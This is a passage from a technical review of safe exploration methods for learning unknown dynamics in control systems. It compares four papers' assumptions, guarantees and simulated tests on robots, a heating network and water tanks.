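Prajapat and colleagues tested three variants on a simulated unicycle robot, with 40 runs across ten random environments for each task. All three explored the whole reachable region without a violation. Replanning shortened the exploration, and knowing the true Lipschitz constant shortened it further. A simulated car then navigated around unknown obstacles. In one environment the requested destination was unsafe, and the car settled at the best reachable alternative without exploring the whole map. Its home set included every stationary state in the certified area, so it could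 return to safety by braking to a stop, which allowed a short planning horizon. The slowest plan took 0.26 seconds to compute.

These tests favoured the method because the random environments came from GPs and the noise was tiny. The simulations also replaced the theorem's multiplier on the standard deviation with a fixed value of about 1.73 (the square root of β, which the paper sets to 3), so a state on the edge of the certified set has a predicted 4% chance of being unsafe. The absence of failures is good evidence for the planning but little evidence for the theorem's probability.

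Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, assume instead that the obstacles are known and the dynamics are unknown. The target function f now gives the next state from the current state and the control. A plan must stay safe and end in the home set for every f that is plausible under the GP, and for at least one of them it must pass through an informative state. The system may miss that state if the true f differs from the one in the plan, but a large miss is also informative because it shows where the model was wrong. The learner therefore gains information either way, and the proof again bounds how long exploration can last. The accuracy the learner can reach depends on the noise, and unsafe gaps still limit how far it can explore.

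### Systems with random disturbances

Wind can push a drone off course differently each time the drone repeats a manoeuvre. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, a 2025 paper by Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, treats the state X as random and learns its whole probability distribution. The learner starts without a model of the dynamics but needs at least one control known to be safe. A few numbers θ describe each control, such as the directions in which to accelerate.

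For each control θ and time t, the method estimates the probability density of the state, the probability s(θ, t) that g(X(t)) is at least 0, and the probability r(θ, t) that the system is in a state from which it can be reset. The reset condition replaces returnability because the learner has to start each run from the same initial conditions.

1. Run the chosen control several times and estimate the density of the state at the chosen time t. Integrate it over the safe region and the reset region to get s and r.
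2. Fit a kernel regression for each of the three quantities across all controls and times. The regressions share one uncertainty σ(θ, t), with the same form as a GP's standard deviation.
3. Certify a control up to time T if the lower bound on s is at least 1 − α at every moment until T, and the lower bound on r at T is at least 1 − ξ. Here α and ξ are the permitted risks.
4. Choose the certified control and time with the largest σ. Stop when the largest σ is below a threshold η.

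Each round narrows the bounds for similar controls and slightly later times, so the certified set grows to include new controls and longer runs.

The theorem states that the errors in all three estimates are at most proportional to η within the certified set. The number of controls needed is at most proportional to

$$\eta^{-(2+(m+1)/\nu)}$$

up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent, where m is the number of control parameters and ν measures the smoothness of the dynamics. For sufficiently smooth systems the paper simplifies this to η⁻³, provided that the number of runs per control grows as the cube of the number of controls. At those rates, halving the error could take eight times as many controls and 512 times as many runs of each. The theorem also does not say how large the certified set will become, whereas Prajapat and colleagues prove that theirs covers the reachable region.

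The safety condition limits the risk at each moment separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed α. For example, a control that takes the system through ten dangerous moments, each with an independent 10% risk, meets the condition with α = 0.1, but only about 35% of runs stay safe throughout.

The experiment simulated an object moving in a square, with strong random disturbances in one part of the square. Each control accelerated the object in two successive directions over six seconds, then a feedback controller steered it back towards the start. The method started from one safe control and ran for 1,000 rounds at several risk levels, with α = ξ. Stricter limits confined the method to fewer controls. On 1,000 randomly selected controls, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70 with α = 0.1, 0.52 with α = 0.3, 0.37 with α = 0.5 and 0.002 with no limit.

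An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, since always predicting one half would give at most 0.25. The error is probably this large because the regression predicts a safety probability near zero far from its data, where many controls were in fact safe. Underestimating safety is a cautious mistake, and the theorem covers only the certified set. The figures therefore mainly measure how much of the control space the learner never reached, not how accurate it was on the controls it had certified.

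### Switching exploration off

In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) combine learning with the routine operation of a plant. They note that checking a plan against every plausible model of the dynamics, as the 2025 GP method does, takes a lot of computation. Their model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state x from one step to the next. They treat everything except the output layer as known, so the predicted output is a weighted sum θᵀx with unknown weights θ. Bayesian linear regression updates these weights after each measurement, and the computation per update does not grow with the amount of data.

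The regression gives an error bound w(x) on the output. At each step, the exploring controller plans H steps ahead by solving

$$\min\ \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big(\text{cost}_h+c\,s_h\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w(x_h)\ge\varepsilon-s_h,\quad s_h\ge 0$$

The slack s_h measures how far a planned state falls short of the required uncertainty ε, and c is the penalty for it. If ε = 0.16, a state with w = 0.10 has a slack of 0.06. A state with w = 0.30 has no slack, and its extra uncertainty earns no bonus. The controller therefore favors measurements that are informative enough and otherwise aims for a low operating cost. The uncertainty requirement is soft, but the safety constraints are strict. The whole interval for the output must stay within the output limits, and each plan must end in a set of states where the controller can keep the plant safe.

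To decide whether to explore at all, the controller solves two further planning problems. The pessimistic one uses cautious safety limits and adds a charge for uncertainty. The optimistic one may assume any weights consistent with the data, including the most favourable. Exploration stops when

$$J_{\text{pessimistic}}-J_{\text{optimistic}}\le 2L\varepsilon H$$

where J is the planned cost and L is the most that the cost can change per unit of output. A small gap means that even very favourable weights would save little, so further data could not improve the plan much. If prices or targets change and the gap widens, exploration starts again. The theorem guarantees with high probability that the output stays within its limits, that every exploration phase ends, and that the planned cost afterwards is within 2LεH of the best possible with full knowledge and slightly tightened limits. A 2022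 method by Lew and colleagues also adapted a network's output layer safely, but according to the paper it did not guarantee that exploration would end.

The test simulated one day of a district heating system with a heating station and five customers. The controller set the temperature of the water leaving the station every five minutes and planned two hours ahead. It had to keep the station's power and the temperature at the most distant customer within limits. It explored until about 4 a.m. and then focused on reducing cost.

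| Controller | Cost for the day | Average computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 80 °C | €7,458.89 | not reported |
| Full knowledge of the model | €7,199.90 | 0.4 s |
| Learning during operation | €7,207.62 | 1.6 s |

The learning controller achieved 97% of the possible saving and kept both outputs within their limits, but most of its model was correct from the start. The team had trained the network on ten days of data from a physical simulator and gave the controller the network's hidden layers unchanged. The controller had to learn only the 14 output weights, starting each at 30% of its true value. The test therefore does not show what happens when the hidden layers misrepresent the plant, as they probably would with a real plant.

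Like safe optimisation, this stopping rule can leave the model inaccurate at settings the controller does not need for its goal. An engineer who needs to know f across the whole safe region should keep exploring until w is below ε everywhere the system can safely go.

### Filtering controls through a stability condition

Many plants already have an approximate linear model and a controller that keeps them near an operating point. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, start from these and use a GP to learn the remaining dynamics d(x):

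$$\dot x = Ax+Bu+d(x)$$

Here x is the deviation from the operating point and u is the control. To judge safety, they use a Lyapunov function V(x), a measure of distance from the operating point that the existing controller makes smaller over time. At each step the method picks the control closest to the existing controller's choice, u₀, that keeps V falling even if the GP is wrong by β standard deviations:

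$$\min_{u,\;s\ge 0}\ \|u-u_0\|^2+\rho s$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V^\top(Ax+Bu+\mu)+\beta\sigma\|\nabla V\|+\lambda V\le s$$

μ and σ are the GP's mean and standard deviation for d(x), λ is the required rate of decrease, and ρ is the penalty on the slack s. The check looks only one step ahead, which makes it quick to solve.

The slack ensures that the problem always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. Suppose there is one state variable, with A = 0, B = 1, V = x², x = 1, μ = 0.3, βσ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5. The condition becomes 2u + 1.9 ≤ s, so u must be −0.95 or lower for zero slack. If the actuator can only reach −0.8, the slack is 0.3, and V still falls at a rate of at least 0.2. If it can only reach −0.5, the slack is 0.9, and V may rise at a rate of up to 0.4, moving the system away from the operating point. If the penalty ρ is too small, the solution can have nonzero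 slack even when a control with zero slack is available.

The safety theorem covers only zero slack, although the example shows that a slack below λV is also harmless for the step where it occurs. Even for zero slack, the proof is only a sketch. A falling V brings the system closer to the operating point, but the GP could be less certain at the next state, leaving no permitted control that passes the test. A full proof would have to rule this out, as the predictive methods do by planning a return to a home set.

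The formula also gives the learner no incentive to explore. The paper includes a version that rewards uncertainty, but it evaluates the reward at the current state, which the control can no longer change, so the reward does not affect the choice of control. In the tests, the learner explored by moving between targets that a separate score selected.

On a simulated system with two state variables, the certified set grew by 27.7% over 12 rounds without a violation. During the first three rounds, however, only 37% of the test values fell within the GP's nominal 95% intervals. The safety condition relies on those intervals, so the guarantee cannot explain the absence of violations in these rounds. From the fourth round on, the intervals contained all the test values. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on calibration and suggest widening the intervals using held-out data, but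 a new machine has little data to hold out.

The second test simulated three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the filter, one level dipped to 44.8% when its target was 45.2%. With the filter, there were no violations in about 2,000 seconds. The full GP took 66.5 seconds to compute, far too long for a controller that acts every second. An approximation based on 20 representative points took 0.03 seconds, but for one tank its 95% intervals contained only 83.5% of the test values.

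### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Needed beforehand | Guarantee | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues (2024) | Exact dynamics, a safe home set, a limit on the norm of g | Safe at all times with high probability; explores the whole returnable region to accuracy ε in finite time | Simulated unicycle and car |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | One safe control that allows a reset, smooth dynamics, limits on the norms of s and r | Limited risk at each moment; accurate estimates within the certified set | Simulated moving object |
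| Boca de Giuli and colleagues | The network's hidden layers, a limit on the error of the initial weights, a safe set in which to end each plan | Safe at all times with high probability; exploration ends; cost close to the best possible | Simulated heating network |
| Tonini and colleagues | A linear model with a stabilising controller, a limit on the norm of the remaining dynamics | Safe with high probability while the slack is zero, according to a proof sketch | Simulated polynomial system and water tanks |

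None of the four tests ran on hardware. For an engineer with a new test bench, the choice of method depends mainly on which part of the system is already understood. The 2024 method has the strongest exploration guarantee but needs the exact dynamics, which are often what the engineer wants to learn. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method needs the least knowledge of the dynamics but has to repeat every control many times from the same starting conditions. That may be practical for a small robot but far too slow for an engine that has to cool down between runs.
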